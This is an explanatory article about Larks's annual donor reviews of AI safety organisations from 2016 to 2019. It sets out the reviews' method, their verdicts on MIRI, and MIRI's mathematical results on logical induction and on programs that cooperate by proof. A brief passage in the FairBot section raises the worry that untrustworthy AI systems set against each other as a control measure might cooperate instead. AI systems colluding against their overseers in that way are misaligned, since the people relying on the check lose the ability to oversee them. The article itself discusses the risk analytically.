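# Annual donor reviews of AI safety organisations and their verdicts on MIRI, 2016–2019

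## What were the annual reviews of AI safety organisations, and who were they for?

Every December from 2016 to 2019, a writer using the name Larks published a long review of the year's research on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Larks compared each organisation's papers with its spending, and ended each review by announcing where Larks would donate. The reviews appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the later ones also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early argument about AI risk took place.

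All four reviews had a section on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that worked mainly on mathematics in these years. Larks favoured it in 2016 and 2017 but declined to donate to it in 2018, a month after MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal.

### The donors and the gap

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Its donors range from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on giving away their multibillion-dollar fortune, to people with ordinary salaries who pick a charity or two at the end of the year. Larks wrote for donors closer to the latter, and only for those who had already chosen AI risk as their cause. The reviews did not compare it with other causes, such as providing malaria nets.

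Larks modelled the reviews on the work of GiveWell and securities analysts. GiveWell investigates global health charities and publishes recommendations so that donors need not repeat the work themselves. Securities analysts study companies and tell investors which shares look worth the price. Following the second model, Larks used the 2016 review to urge every organisation to publish a short statement each year, preferably in early December, with last year's goals, how far it had met them, and a table of three years' income and spending. Larks also suggested that senior staff passing through New York or London hold informal question sessions for donors, much as company executives visit their investors' offices.

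Neither model fits very well, because nobody can measure how much a theorem lowers the risk from AI, whereas GiveWell can estimate years of life gained and an analyst can look at profits. Larks said so at the outset and warned that the comparison would involve a lot of judgement.

It was still a comparison, and Larks could find no other in 2016. Open Philanthropy had assessed MIRI that year and granted it $500,000 despite making many criticisms. Larks complained that the assessment did not compare MIRI with any alternative, and also disliked the shared houses and romantic ties in its disclosures. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), had publicly explained why he was giving to MIRI. But he could not properly donate to his own employer, so other donors could not tell from his choice whether MIRI or FHI was the better place for their money, which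 a person with one donation to make needed to know.

By 2017 Larks had another reason to write the reviews. Nick Beckstead was then both an officer at Open Philanthropy and the manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which let smaller donors delegate their giving decisions. Larks thought Beckstead was probably much the better informed of the two, but did not want the health of the field to depend on one person. As far as Larks knew, nobody else attempted a comparison in 2017 or 2018 either.

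### MIRI and agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Nate Soares led it during the years of the reviews. MIRI spent about $1.75 million in 2016. Larks described it as the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

Its best-known programme was agent foundations, mathematical research on how an idealised agent should reason, learn and decide. A textbook agent stands outside its world, like a player in front of a chessboard, and chooses the best move by working out where each one leads. For a real AI system, problems arise even in very simple cases because it runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to model and might reason about its own program.

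MIRI's researchers wanted an account of reasoning in which what they called the five-and-ten problem could not happen. In this problem, an agent that knows its own source code chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note by proving statements of the form "if I take this note, I get so much". If the agent finds a proof that it will take the $5, it can also prove that it gets nothing if it takes the $10, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. It therefore takes the $5, and the proof it started from turns out to be correct. The agent takes the wrong note even though no step in its reasoning is false. Logicians can show that such a proof exists for some designs of agent.

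Almost nobody outside MIRI was working on questions like this, which was a large part of the appeal for Larks. It also made the work hard for outsiders to judge. Its usefulness depended on a long-term view of how AI would develop, and there was rarely an immediate application that could show whether the research was any good. Larks admitted to not really following the mathematics of one MIRI paper in 2016 and to not really understanding another in 2017. Donors with less time and mathematical knowledge were unlikely to do better alone.

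### How the series grew

Four other organisations appear throughout the series. FHI, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was large and did both technical and strategy work. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, worked closer to mainstream machine learning. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) studied several catastrophic risks, including AI.

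| Review | Main organisations compared | Changes in scope |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | MIRI, FHI, CSER, GCRI, Future of Life Institute, Global Priorities Project; short entries on CHAI, OpenAI, AI Impacts and a few others | First comparison; Larks added AI Impacts on 14 December |
| December 2017 | MIRI, GCRI, CSER, AI Impacts; brief notes on CHAI and FHI | FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the analysis |
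| December 2018 | About eighteen, including MIRI, FHI, CHAI, CSER, GCRI, Ought, OpenAI and DeepMind | First detailed look at CHAI; a long statement of method; estimates of financial reserves |
| December 2019 | About eighteen again, with newcomers such as AI Safety Camp and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Topic tags on papers; a section on grantmakers |

The growth was uneven. Larks's day job limited the 2017 review, and FHI's request removed a candidate that Larks would otherwise have rated as strong. Each review covered roughly December to November, because Larks wrote before the year ended and wanted to include whatever the previous edition had missed.

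From 2018 on, the reviews were meant to do more than guide donations. They covered OpenAI and DeepMind even though Larks did not think a small donor could meaningfully support them. Larks suggested applying for a job instead, at least at DeepMind. The bibliographies listed many dozens of papers, a good number of them from universities and companies that were not seeking donations. One reader of the 2017 review planned to use it as a reading list for moving into technical safety work. By 2019 Larks was advising people not to read the review from start to finish, and had labelled the papers by topic so that readers could search for what they wanted.

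The 2019 review also addressed readers who found it too difficult to evaluate organisations themselves and preferred to give to a fund. Larks pointed out that these donors would have to judge the fund's evaluators instead of the organisations, which is also true of donors who rely on Larks's reviews.

### Who Larks was

Larks wrote under a pseudonym but disclosed a fair amount of personal background. Larks worked in finance and mentioned starting at a new hedge fund in 2018. Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, had volunteered briefly at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and had once applied for a job at FHI. Larks also had friends at many of the organisations under review, including MIRI.

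In 2017 and 2018, Larks also denied having any financial ties to the organisations other than as a donor, or ever having been romantically involved with anyone who had worked at one. Larks probably felt obliged to include the second denial after the remarks about Open Philanthropy's disclosures in 2016. The 2017 review suggested that readers worried about bias should give GCRI extra weight, because Larks had friends at MIRI, FHI, CSER, CHAI and AI Impacts but none at GCRI. Larks acknowledged that having no friends at GCRI also meant knowing less about it.

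For the verdicts on MIRI, Larks's most important tie is probably having donated to it consistently for many years before 2018. Someone with that history, who had also spent a summer inside the organisation, presumably began each review well disposed towards it. This is a reason to discount the praise in 2016 and 2017 a little, and to give more weight to the refusal in 2018.

Larks showed drafts to most of the organisations before publishing. In 2016 these included MIRI, FHI, CSER and GCRI, though CSER was too busy with its annual conference to respond. By 2018 each organisation saw only its own section. This practice catches mistakes, but it also gives organisations a chance to influence their own reviews, and some of that influence is visible. Larks removed some language about the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a group that supports university researchers, from the 2018 review at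 its request. That year GCRI also gave Larks information that Larks could not share and that may have affected the decision about GCRI. In the 2019 review, Larks mentioned that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted one of MIRI's papers on decision theory, and told readers that MIRI had suggested including this. Larks declined to evaluate Open Philanthropy in 2019, citing a conflict of interest.

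Larks's disclosures gave readers a rough idea of how Larks might be biased, but most readers had to take them on trust because the name was a pseudonym.

### The decisions in cipher

Larks wrote the donation decisions in rot13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so MIRI becomes ZVEV. Because the alphabet has twenty-six letters, applying the cipher again restores the text, and several free websites will do this. Rot13 therefore keeps nothing secret, but people on internet forums have long used it so that readers don't see film endings or puzzle answers by accident.

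Larks wanted readers to reach their own view first, writing in 2017 of wanting to encourage independent decisions and in 2018 advising against skipping to the conclusions. This makes sense in a small community. If several hundred donors all copy one reviewer, they repeat the reviewer's mistakes, and their agreement looks like independent evidence even though it comes from a single opinion. Readers who have already formed an opinion can at least notice when they disagree with the reviewer.

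It is hard to say how well the cipher worked. It covered only the decision, which took up a couple of sentences in 2016 and 2017 and several paragraphs, with reasons, in 2018. The rest of each review was in plain English and contained many opinions. Readers of Larks's comments on MIRI's main 2016 paper would not have been surprised by the encoded decision.

### Reception, and whether any money moved

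The reviews were very popular with readers. When the 2017 edition came out, a commenter noted that its predecessor was tied for the most upvoted post in the EA Forum's history. The 2018 edition won first place and $999 in the EA Forum Prize for December of that year. Three forum moderators and three of the forum's highest-rated users chose the winners, each applying their own criteria. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran the prize, praised Larks for advising readers on how to approach such a long text, hiding the conclusions, and disclosing relevant connections, even though the review criticised the record of CEA's own Long-Term Future Fund. This praise was for clarity and openness, and did not amount to an endorsement of where Larks donated. LessWrong users later voted the 2018 review into the top ten of twenty AI posts, and the site added the 2019 review to its curated list,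 calling it one of the most comprehensive bibliographies of alignment research.

The comments also let organisations and readers respond to the reviews. In 2016 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, objected to the charge that CSER had produced no public research over several years. He explained that its first researcher had arrived only in autumn 2015, and that before then he had been the sole employee, working part-time to raise funds and organise lectures. In 2018 he listed fourteen publications from the period that Larks had left out. A reader in 2019 corrected the definition of a technical term. Such errors are to be expected when one person covers a whole field around a full-time job, and Larks apologised in advance for some of them. But they suggest that the reviews' details deserve less confidence than their broad comparisons.

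Nobody seems to have estimated how much money Larks's reviews moved, as GiveWell does for its own recommendations, and the reviews don't give the size of Larks's own gifts. The remaining evidence is anecdotal and includes two readers' comments on the 2017 review. One, asked whether a year-round blog would be useful, replied that it would affect their donations less than holiday posts like the review, because they gave once a year. That implies some influence on at least one person's giving. Another strongly agreed with Larks and reported giving to GCRI in 2016 and to MIRI in 2017, but said they chose MIRI because they had a good experience working there.

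## How did the annual reviews judge an organisation?

Larks collected about twelve months of an organisation's papers, decided how much credit it deserved for those written with outsiders, judged what each paper contributed, and compared these contributions with the organisation's spending. This gave a rough idea of average cost-effectiveness. Larks then asked whether the next dollar donated would do better or worse than the average dollar.

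Larks gave no scores at any step, and a longer list of papers did not guarantee a better verdict. In both 2017 and 2018 Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and described the final weighing as subjective, so readers could not have calculated the donations from the comments on each paper.

### Collecting the papers

Each review's year began in the previous December, so FHI got credit in 2016 for a December 2015 paper on how a machine could learn what people want when they are ignorant or inconsistent, though FHI had presumably done that work earlier in 2015. Larks pointed out that FHI was presumably also doing research in 2016 that outsiders couldn't see yet. The two errors roughly cancel for an organisation that stays the same size.

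When a reader asked in 2018 how Larks found papers, Larks admitted to having no great system. Larks checked the websites of organisations and important authors, followed the references in recent papers, and looked up who had cited well-known ones. Larks also asked organisations what was missing, read a weekly AI alignment newsletter by Rohin Shah, a researcher at CHAI, and found other papers by chance on social media. This worked best for organisations that kept their publication pages up to date, and Larks complained more than once that many did not.

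Larks focused on papers partly because they are much easier to judge than outreach. Interest in AI safety grew a lot in these years, but Larks couldn't tell whom to credit for it. Workshops were just as hard to assess from outside, and Larks expected the good ones to lead to papers, which the reviews would count anyway.

The choice also reflected a view about how the risk would be reduced. Larks believed that governments mostly follow outside experts on technical subjects, so no useful policy would come until leading machine learning researchers agreed it was needed. Campaigning for regulation before then could turn those researchers against safety work, and Larks thought outreach to the general public about policy probably did more harm than good. A commenter on the 2016 review replied that this view made more sense for someone who thought the field was already on or near a path to success.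 The commenter was more pessimistic and so preferred riskier strategies in which much of the public came to understand the problem. The reviews don't resolve this disagreement, and a donor who agreed with the commenter had reason to give outreach groups much more credit than Larks did.

Larks treated most technical blog posts as work in progress and expected organisations to write up their results as papers, with or without peer review, so that donors and newcomers to the field could assess them. Larks applied this rule less strictly over time, and in 2018 reviewed several series of blog posts, Shah's newsletter, and CSER's modification of the computer game *Civilization V*, which lets players research superintelligence.

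Larks gave little weight to organisations' own accounts of how well a year had gone. In 2019, Larks thought the differences between these accounts mostly came from how optimistic each organisation was or how keen it was to sell itself.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers at different institutions wrote many of the papers together, so Larks had to divide the credit. Larks assumed that the first author had usually done most of the work and that the others' shares fell off sharply, but noted that some fields, such as economics, list authors alphabetically. If an author belonged to both a university and an existential risk organisation, Larks credited the organisation. If an author had ties to several such organisations, Larks used judgement, for instance assigning Stuart Armstrong to FHI instead of MIRI.

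For example, Larks gave MIRI only partial credit for a 2016 paper on how AI systems can reason about one another. Two of its three authors were at MIRI, but the lead author, Jan Leike, had been at the Australian National University (ANU). Larks added that some of the underlying ideas came from Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI. Another ANU paper came out of a workshop that MIRI had sponsored, but Larks doubted that MIRI should get much credit for it, since the university was producing good work in any case.

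Larks acknowledged an objection to reducing an organisation's credit for papers involving outside researchers. An organisation that persuades a university researcher to work on AI safety helps the field to grow, and the rule penalises it for doing so. The objection is strongest for organisations that deliberately work through others. CSER, for example, claimed in 2018 that many papers in a journal issue edited by one of its researchers would not have existed without it. Larks found this plausible, but had not had time to review all the papers from outside CSER.

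### Judging contribution and replaceability

Larks judged papers against several problems, with no common unit for comparing progress on them. A strategy paper might offer new insight into how AI development was likely to go, while a technical paper might make progress on how an AI should act when it is unsure what is right.

Larks generally valued mathematical work highly. It was a credible sign of quality to donors and mainstream researchers, and its results accumulate, since a new theorem rarely makes an old one less useful. But a second paper introducing newcomers to the field's open problems adds less than it seems to, because a better introduction tends to replace the previous one. By 2018 Larks had also become less interested in papers on general strategy, because fewer of them were changing Larks's views.

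Larks also considered replaceability, the likelihood that someone else would have produced the same research anyway. In the 2016 review, Larks asked whether AI researchers who were not concerned with safety would have written the paper for their own reasons. If they probably would have, a donation that funded it achieved very little.

As an invented example, suppose a paper is worth 10 units and there is an 80% chance that someone else would have produced it. Its authors have added 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 units. A paper worth only 5 units, with a 10% chance of appearing otherwise, adds 5 × (1 − 0.1) = 4.5 units, so it is the better one to fund. Larks never did this arithmetic, and real cases are messier, since often someone else would probably have written the paper two years later.

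MIRI did very well on this test because almost nobody else was working on its questions. FHI and GCRI did well too, so the test was better at distinguishing safety organisations from ordinary AI research than from each other. It doesn't measure whether the research is useful. Other researchers may neglect a question because it is unfashionable, even if it is important, or because they have looked at it and found it unpromising. Larks judged usefulness separately from replaceability, and in 2016 considered MIRI's work harder to replace but was more confident that FHI's would be useful.

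Some safety work may have counted against an organisation. In 2017 Larks was reluctant to give much credit to papers that made present-day systems safer without addressing the larger problems, because such work probably brought unsafe human-level AI closer. Other donors believed that advanced AI would grow out of existing machine learning, and that researchers could only test their ideas on existing systems. In 2018 Larks suggested that people who held this view would be more likely to give to CHAI, and those who preferred to reason directly about superintelligent AI to MIRI. Larks did not know how to weigh the two approaches against each other, and reading more papers would not have resolved that uncertainty.

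### Why organisations, and why established ones

In 2016 Larks considered whether a donor impressed by a paper should pay its author directly, using the example of Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of a MIRI paper. Larks decided that giving to organisations was better because it helped keep them accountable, but also argued that the choice might matter less than it appears. If only the researchers' skill matters, and the same people will find jobs somewhere in the field, it makes little difference which employer gets the money. If some organisations are better at finding good people, donors still need to judge the organisations.

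Reviewing organisations leaves out independent researchers. Larks seems to have come to see that as a problem, and in 2018 announced a plan to pay individuals for useful work they had already done, with no application process. The plan kept the preference for finished work over promises.

Larks acknowledged from the beginning that judging organisations by their past output puts new ones at a disadvantage. The 2016 review defended this approach by arguing that most newcomers had enough money to operate for a few years, and that donors could assess them once they had produced something. CHAI, for example, had just opened with more than $5 million. Larks thought that if it couldn't produce a substantial amount of research with that, more money was unlikely to help. The exception would be a threshold effect, for example if $6 million was enough to hire a critical mass of talented people but $5.9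 million wasn't.

In 2017 Larks added a comparison with start-ups, which raise money from investors who know the founders and sell shares to the public only once outsiders can check their results. Larks thought that people close to a new charity should likewise fund it until it had a record that less expert donors could judge. This is sensible advice for a donor without inside knowledge, but it depends on someone else taking the early risk, without which CHAI would not have had a first year to assess.

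### Spending

Larks usually got the spending figures from the organisations. FHI could not supply a figure for 2015 because of a staff absence. Larks converted FHI's 2016 figure from £1.1 million.

| Organisation | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | about $1.75m | about $1.9m | $3.75m | $6.0m |
| FHI | about $1.4m | left out at its request | no figure | no figure |
| GCRI | about $170,000 | about $117,000 | $140,000 | $250,000 |
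| CSER | no figure | about £750,000 (annual budget) | £789,000 (2017–18) | £801,000 (2018–19) |
| CHAI | no figure | no figure | $1.45m | $2.0m |
| AI Impacts | no figure | about $60,000 (annual budget) | about $90,000 | about $316,000 |

Larks discussed six papers from MIRI and six from GCRI in the 2017 review. Dividing these sums by the number of papers gives about $317,000 per paper for MIRI and $19,500 for GCRI. By this crude measure, GCRI looks about sixteen times as efficient.

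But GCRI's and MIRI's papers were very different. Two of GCRI's were general introductions to catastrophic risk, and another dealt with nuclear war and comets. Larks thought three of MIRI's mainly restated its earlier work, while others contained new mathematics, which can take years and may produce nothing useful. MIRI had also published much of its research that year in online posts, which Larks chose not to count until MIRI wrote them up. GCRI's budget covered several risks besides AI, so dividing all of it by its number of AI papers would make GCRI look more expensive than it was.

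Larks did not calculate a cost per paper, but was impressed every year from 2016 to 2018 by how much GCRI produced for its budget. The sixteenfold gap between GCRI and MIRI in cost per paper is probably meaningful, but it doesn't mean that a dollar to GCRI reduced the risk from AI sixteen times as much as a dollar to MIRI.

### From the average to the marginal donation

GCRI's low costs also show why an average can mislead a donor. Very small organisations have few coordination problems, and their founders are often willing to work for little or nothing, but the next employee will probably want a proper salary. Larks therefore expected very small organisations to become less productive as they grew, while larger ones had already lost these advantages and could grow without losing them again. Larks also distinguished between the ways small groups planned to grow. In 2018 GCRI wanted to make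 its part-time staff full-time, which seemed fairly safe because donors already knew what those people could do, whereas AI Impacts, a small group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, planned to hire new people.

Other practical details affected what an extra donation would buy. Oxford required the Global Priorities Institute, a research group in philosophy and economics, to have the money for a researcher's whole four- or five-year contract before hiring them. A gift covering one year's salary might therefore not be enough to hire anyone. The Global Priorities Project had become part of CEA, and Larks worried in 2016 that CEA could respond to a gift for the project by spending less of its own money on it.

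When Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI in 2016, it tried to estimate the value of an additional donation more directly. It asked to focus on papers by recent employees, reasoning that new money would pay for more people like them. Larks thought this was plausibly a mistake, drawing on experience of judging companies. A company whose main business is in trouble can hide this by buying smaller, fast-growing firms. A research organisation can similarly hide its founders' declining output by hiring productive newcomers.

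In an invented example, five founding researchers write ten papers a year between them. They hire three people, who write two papers each, and the founders' own output falls to six. The new hires look productive, but the organisation's total has risen only from ten to twelve, so each hire has added just two-thirds of a paper. Larks suspected that without the new hires, the founders would have worked harder to keep the organisation's output above some minimum, and that this was why several effective altruist organisations had grown without producing proportionately more. A commenter asked which organisations Larks had in mind.

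Larks gave no evidence of this happening at MIRI, and the 2016 review suggested the opposite. Larks thought that people other than the founders had done the best work of the year at both MIRI and FHI, and took that as a good sign for growth. Open Philanthropy's approach works if a new hire has little effect on everyone else's output. Larks was worried about hires who do affect it. To detect those cases, a donor would have to compare an organisation's total output before and after it grew, which isn't possible with a review of a single year's papers.

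### Runway

In 2018 Larks began to estimate each organisation's runway, which is how long it could keep operating on the money it already had. Larks used this as a measure of how urgently an organisation needed donations. The formula was:

runway = (cash and grants) / (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

A hypothetical organisation with $3 million in cash and grants, a budget of $2 million for next year, and a backer who has promised $0.5 million a year would need to draw $1.5 million a year from its reserves. Its runway is therefore $3m / ($2m − $0.5m) = 2 years. Without subtracting the backer's contribution from the budget, the answer would be a year and a half. The $3 million must exclude the promised money, or the calculation would count it twice.

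The result is sensitive to an organisation's plans. When Larks wrote, AI Impacts had just over $400,000, which would last a little more than a year at the $360,000 it hoped to spend in 2019 but over four years at its 2018 rate. An ambitious organisation can therefore appear to need money more than a cautious one with the same bank balance. The result also depends on when donations are counted. GCRI had about $280,000, most of it from a $250,000 gift that arrived after some other organisations had reported their finances, and Larks wondered whether it was fair to include it. Some organisations were also much more open about their money than others, so Larks called the estimates only suggestive. In 2019 Larks in effect reported a simpler figure, cash and pledged funding divided by the next year's budget, and called it very naive.

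Larks thought a year of runway should normally be enough. Reserves help a charity survive a bad fundraising season, but money held in reserve isn't funding research. Larks also thought a rich charity was more likely to go astray, because it has less need to convince donors that it is doing good work.

Larks concluded from this reasoning that a charity could lose its whole budget by wanting a larger reserve than its donors think it needs. For example, a charity has $1 million in reserve and spends $1 million a year. Its donors consider one year's reserve sufficient, but the charity wants two, so it cuts its spending to $500,000. The donors now think $500,000 in reserve is plenty and stop giving until the reserve falls to that level, at which point the charity cuts its spending again. Eventually it has no budget, and the money has gone to groups that turn donations into research more quickly.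 Larks regarded this as a good outcome, but it is good only if those groups can do research of similar value, which is uncertain when an organisation's main attraction is that nobody else would do its work.

A commenter's more practical objection was that a charity with twelve months of runway and one fundraising drive a year comes close to bankruptcy every year. Most charities could probably raise money in less time if they did nothing else, but being free to do other things is valuable. With eighteen months, a charity whose drive went badly would still have at least six months to find a solution.

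Larks replied that charities receive money in two waves, one in December and the other over the rest of the year. A charity with twelve months of runway at the start of December could raise nothing and still survive until the following December, when donors could rescue it. But Larks conceded that this was rather unfair to the other December donors, because it meant holding back in the expectation that they would give first, and agreed that eighteen months might be a more reasonable threshold. The difference mattered for MIRI, which reported about a year and a half of reserves in 2018, comfortably more than twelve months but only just enough to meet an eighteen-month threshold.

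### Where the method was weak

Organisations usually spend money on research well before they publish it, so a method that compares one year's papers with the same year's spending will make an organisation that has just hired several people look unproductive. The clearest case was CSER, which Larks criticised in 2016 for publishing nothing. CSER replied that it had several pieces in peer review. In 2018 its director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, added to his earlier defence by explaining that most of its researchers had started in the middle of 2016, finished their first projects during 2017, and then submitted them to journals. He considered 2018 a better guide to CSER's normal output and expected more in 2019. He had also spent much of his own time setting up another research centre in Cambridge, which would not have appeared in a list of CSER's papers.

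Larks accepted in 2018 that timing might explain the earlier lack of papers. But donors had already read two reviews, and the method didn't correct for an organisation's age or growth. Comparing several years of papers with several years of spending would have been the simplest remedy. Larks instead hoped that output didn't vary too much from year to year, and refused to credit the same work twice. Each verdict therefore depended heavily on whether an important paper came out in the year under review.

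FHI asked to be left out of the 2017 review, so Larks briefly praised two of its papers but did not compare it with other organisations. Donors who followed that year's review were therefore choosing only among organisations that had agreed to take part. Larks could have reviewed FHI's public papers anyway, and did so in 2018, when FHI did not reply to questions about donations. But Larks relied on organisations for financial figures and explanations of difficult work, and might have lost some of that help by ignoring their wishes.

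Readers could also overestimate how closely Larks had checked the research. In 2018 Larks disclosed generally not checking the proofs and trusting researchers to report their simulations honestly. An error in a proof would have gone unnoticed, which matters most for organisations like MIRI that mainly produced mathematics. After reading two 2016 FHI papers on designing an AI that people can safely interrupt, Larks was less sure of understanding the approach than before, but decided that the researchers seemed to have a coherent programme and trusted that it made sense. The comments helped a little, as in 2017, when two researchers whose papers Larks had reviewed wrote in to explain puzzling results.

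Larks was also more willing to publish praise than criticism. The 2017 review referred to many papers that might speed up dangerous AI without naming them. In 2018 Larks complained that the field was producing a lot of poor work, that peer review was extremely bad at catching it, and that because researchers politely ignored it, everyone had to discover the problem separately. Larks still mostly followed this habit, not wanting to be the only one to break it. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether Larks had disliked a missing paper, never read it, or never heard of it.

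Larks's friendships probably had a similar effect on what readers saw, because they made some organisations easier for Larks to learn about than others. In 2017 and 2018, Larks thanked MIRI for being generous with its time in explaining its work. An abstract research programme can look much better after a patient explanation, and organisations with less access to Larks had to rely more on their papers.

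Larks ran short of time every year. In 2016 Larks read more than 26 papers by recipients of Future of Life Institute grants but still couldn't cover them all, and in 2018 Larks did not manage to evaluate the Foresight Institute, another small group seeking donations. Larks gave priority to organisations that readers could fund, so papers from universities and companies got the least attention. When a reader asked why the 2018 review had left out *Distill*, a journal known for research on what happens inside neural networks, Larks replied that this wasn't really Larks's field and that time had run out. These priorities were reasonable for a guide to donations, but they weakened the replaceability test, because a reviewer can't judge whether mainstream researchers would have produced a paper anyway without knowing what those researchers are producing.

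## Why did the 2016 and 2017 reviews favour MIRI?

In 2016 Larks favoured MIRI because its researchers had produced or helped produce three mathematical results that seemed important and that probably nobody else would have worked on. MIRI had no paper of that standard in 2017, so Larks favoured it that year mostly because its research was hard to replace. MIRI also benefited because FHI, its closest rival the year before, had asked to be left out.

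### Logical Induction

Larks's warmest praise in 2016 went to a paper on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things a person could settle just by thinking for long enough. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory only works for reasoners who already know every consequence of their beliefs, which no person or computer does.

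*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced perfect consistency with a weaker requirement, which it explained using a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it must buy or sell that share, so 30% means 30 cents. Each day, traders look for mispriced shares while a slow process publishes proofs. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit its prices. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

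A trader "exploits" the market if the possible values of its holdings, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The possible values on a given day are those under every assignment of true and false to statements that is consistent with the proofs so far. For example, a trader exploits the market if the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and the trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears after ten days, the trader has risked $5. After a hundred days, the trader owns shares worth $100 that cost $50, and the profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. A trader who makes $1,000 once and then stops does not exploit the market, and neither does one who can only keep winning by risking larger and larger sums.

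Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this requirement. Each day the program adds more traders, combines the strategies of all those it has considered so far, and looks for prices at which the combination would make no trades. Some statements make this difficult because they refer to their own price. For example, a statement might be true if and only if its price is below 50 cents. Everyone should buy it below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it is false, so no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues solved this by allowing only strategies that change gradually as prices change. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do nothing at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

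Larks was surprised by how much followed from this one requirement. "Logical Induction" lists seventeen properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted a good reasoner to have. Its algorithm was designed to have only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit in practice, but the paper proves that it also has ten of the others. For example, imagine a program that takes extremely long to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. A logical inductor eventually becomes almost certain that each new output will be 0, 1 or 2, long before anyone could finish running the program to check. The paper compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones. And if no efficient method can predict the digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give a distant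 digit a 10% chance of being a 7.

"Logical Induction" describes its own algorithm as "ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power, doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about, and has guarantees that concern the long run, with poor limits on how long that might be. The paper leaves open how well the algorithm handles questions about what would follow if something false were true, the kind of question that misleads the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

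This impracticality mattered less to Larks than it would have to an engineer, because Larks valued the paper for its model of a reasoning agent, which researchers could use to prove further results before anyone could build such an agent. That is a sensible use for an algorithm too slow to run, but it helps with safety only if real AI systems turn out to resemble the model in the relevant ways. Larks also hoped the work would favour more transparent kinds of AI, but did not explain why it would.

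### Programs that cooperate by proof

Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) is about the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player earns one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

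The situation changes if the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. An earlier researcher had described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies will cooperate, but adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes both defect. Critch studied a sturdier program called FairBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

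When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. This is counterintuitive because each copy seems to be waiting for the other to go first, which suggests that both searches will run out and both copies will defect. Critch reported that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and that all of them, like him, got it wrong at first.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why FairBot cooperates with its copy. It states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". FairBot cooperates if it finds a short enough proof of P, so its code guarantees that if such a proof exists, P is true. Anyone reading the code can prove this guarantee, so by Löb's theorem there is also a proof of P. Both copies find it and cooperate.

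The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so it doesn't directly apply to a program that has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version with limits. His argument starts from a statement S, defined as "if S has a short proof, then P". Suppose S has a short proof. Checking that proof and combining it with S gives a proof of P that is longer but still within FairBot's limit, and FairBot's code then makes P true. So if S has a short proof, P is true. This is S itself, so the reasoning has proved S. As long as that proof of S is short, P follows.

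The difficult part was showing that every step fits within the limit. With an efficient encoding of proofs, the extra length needed for a given k grows roughly like the number of digits in k, whereas FairBot's limit is k itself. The steps therefore fit easily once k is large, though the theorem doesn't specify how large k must be.

Larks called the result "cool and substantive" because it lets two equally powerful agents reach conclusions about each other. Larks also thought it would help with self-improving AI systems, which have to reason about more powerful successors. The paper offers some support for this, because its two programs can cooperate even if they have different limits. But proving that a more powerful program will cooperate in one game is much easier than proving that its conclusions can be trusted in general. Part of the difficulty is Löb's theorem, which implies that no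 consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics that avoid this obstacle, but leaves open whether agents using them would cooperate.

Larks also saw a danger in the result. Some people hoped to get useful work from untrustworthy AI systems by setting them against each other, but FairBot suggests that such systems might cooperate instead. Larks wasn't sure that MIRI would agree with this interpretation.

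### The grain-of-truth result

The third result also concerns agents that have to predict each other. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of possibilities, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it learns. It can learn to predict another agent if that agent's strategy is on its list, in which case game theorists say its beliefs contain a grain of truth. But working out the best response to every strategy on a list usually takes an agent more complicated than anything on the list, so if two such agents meet, neither is on the other's list.

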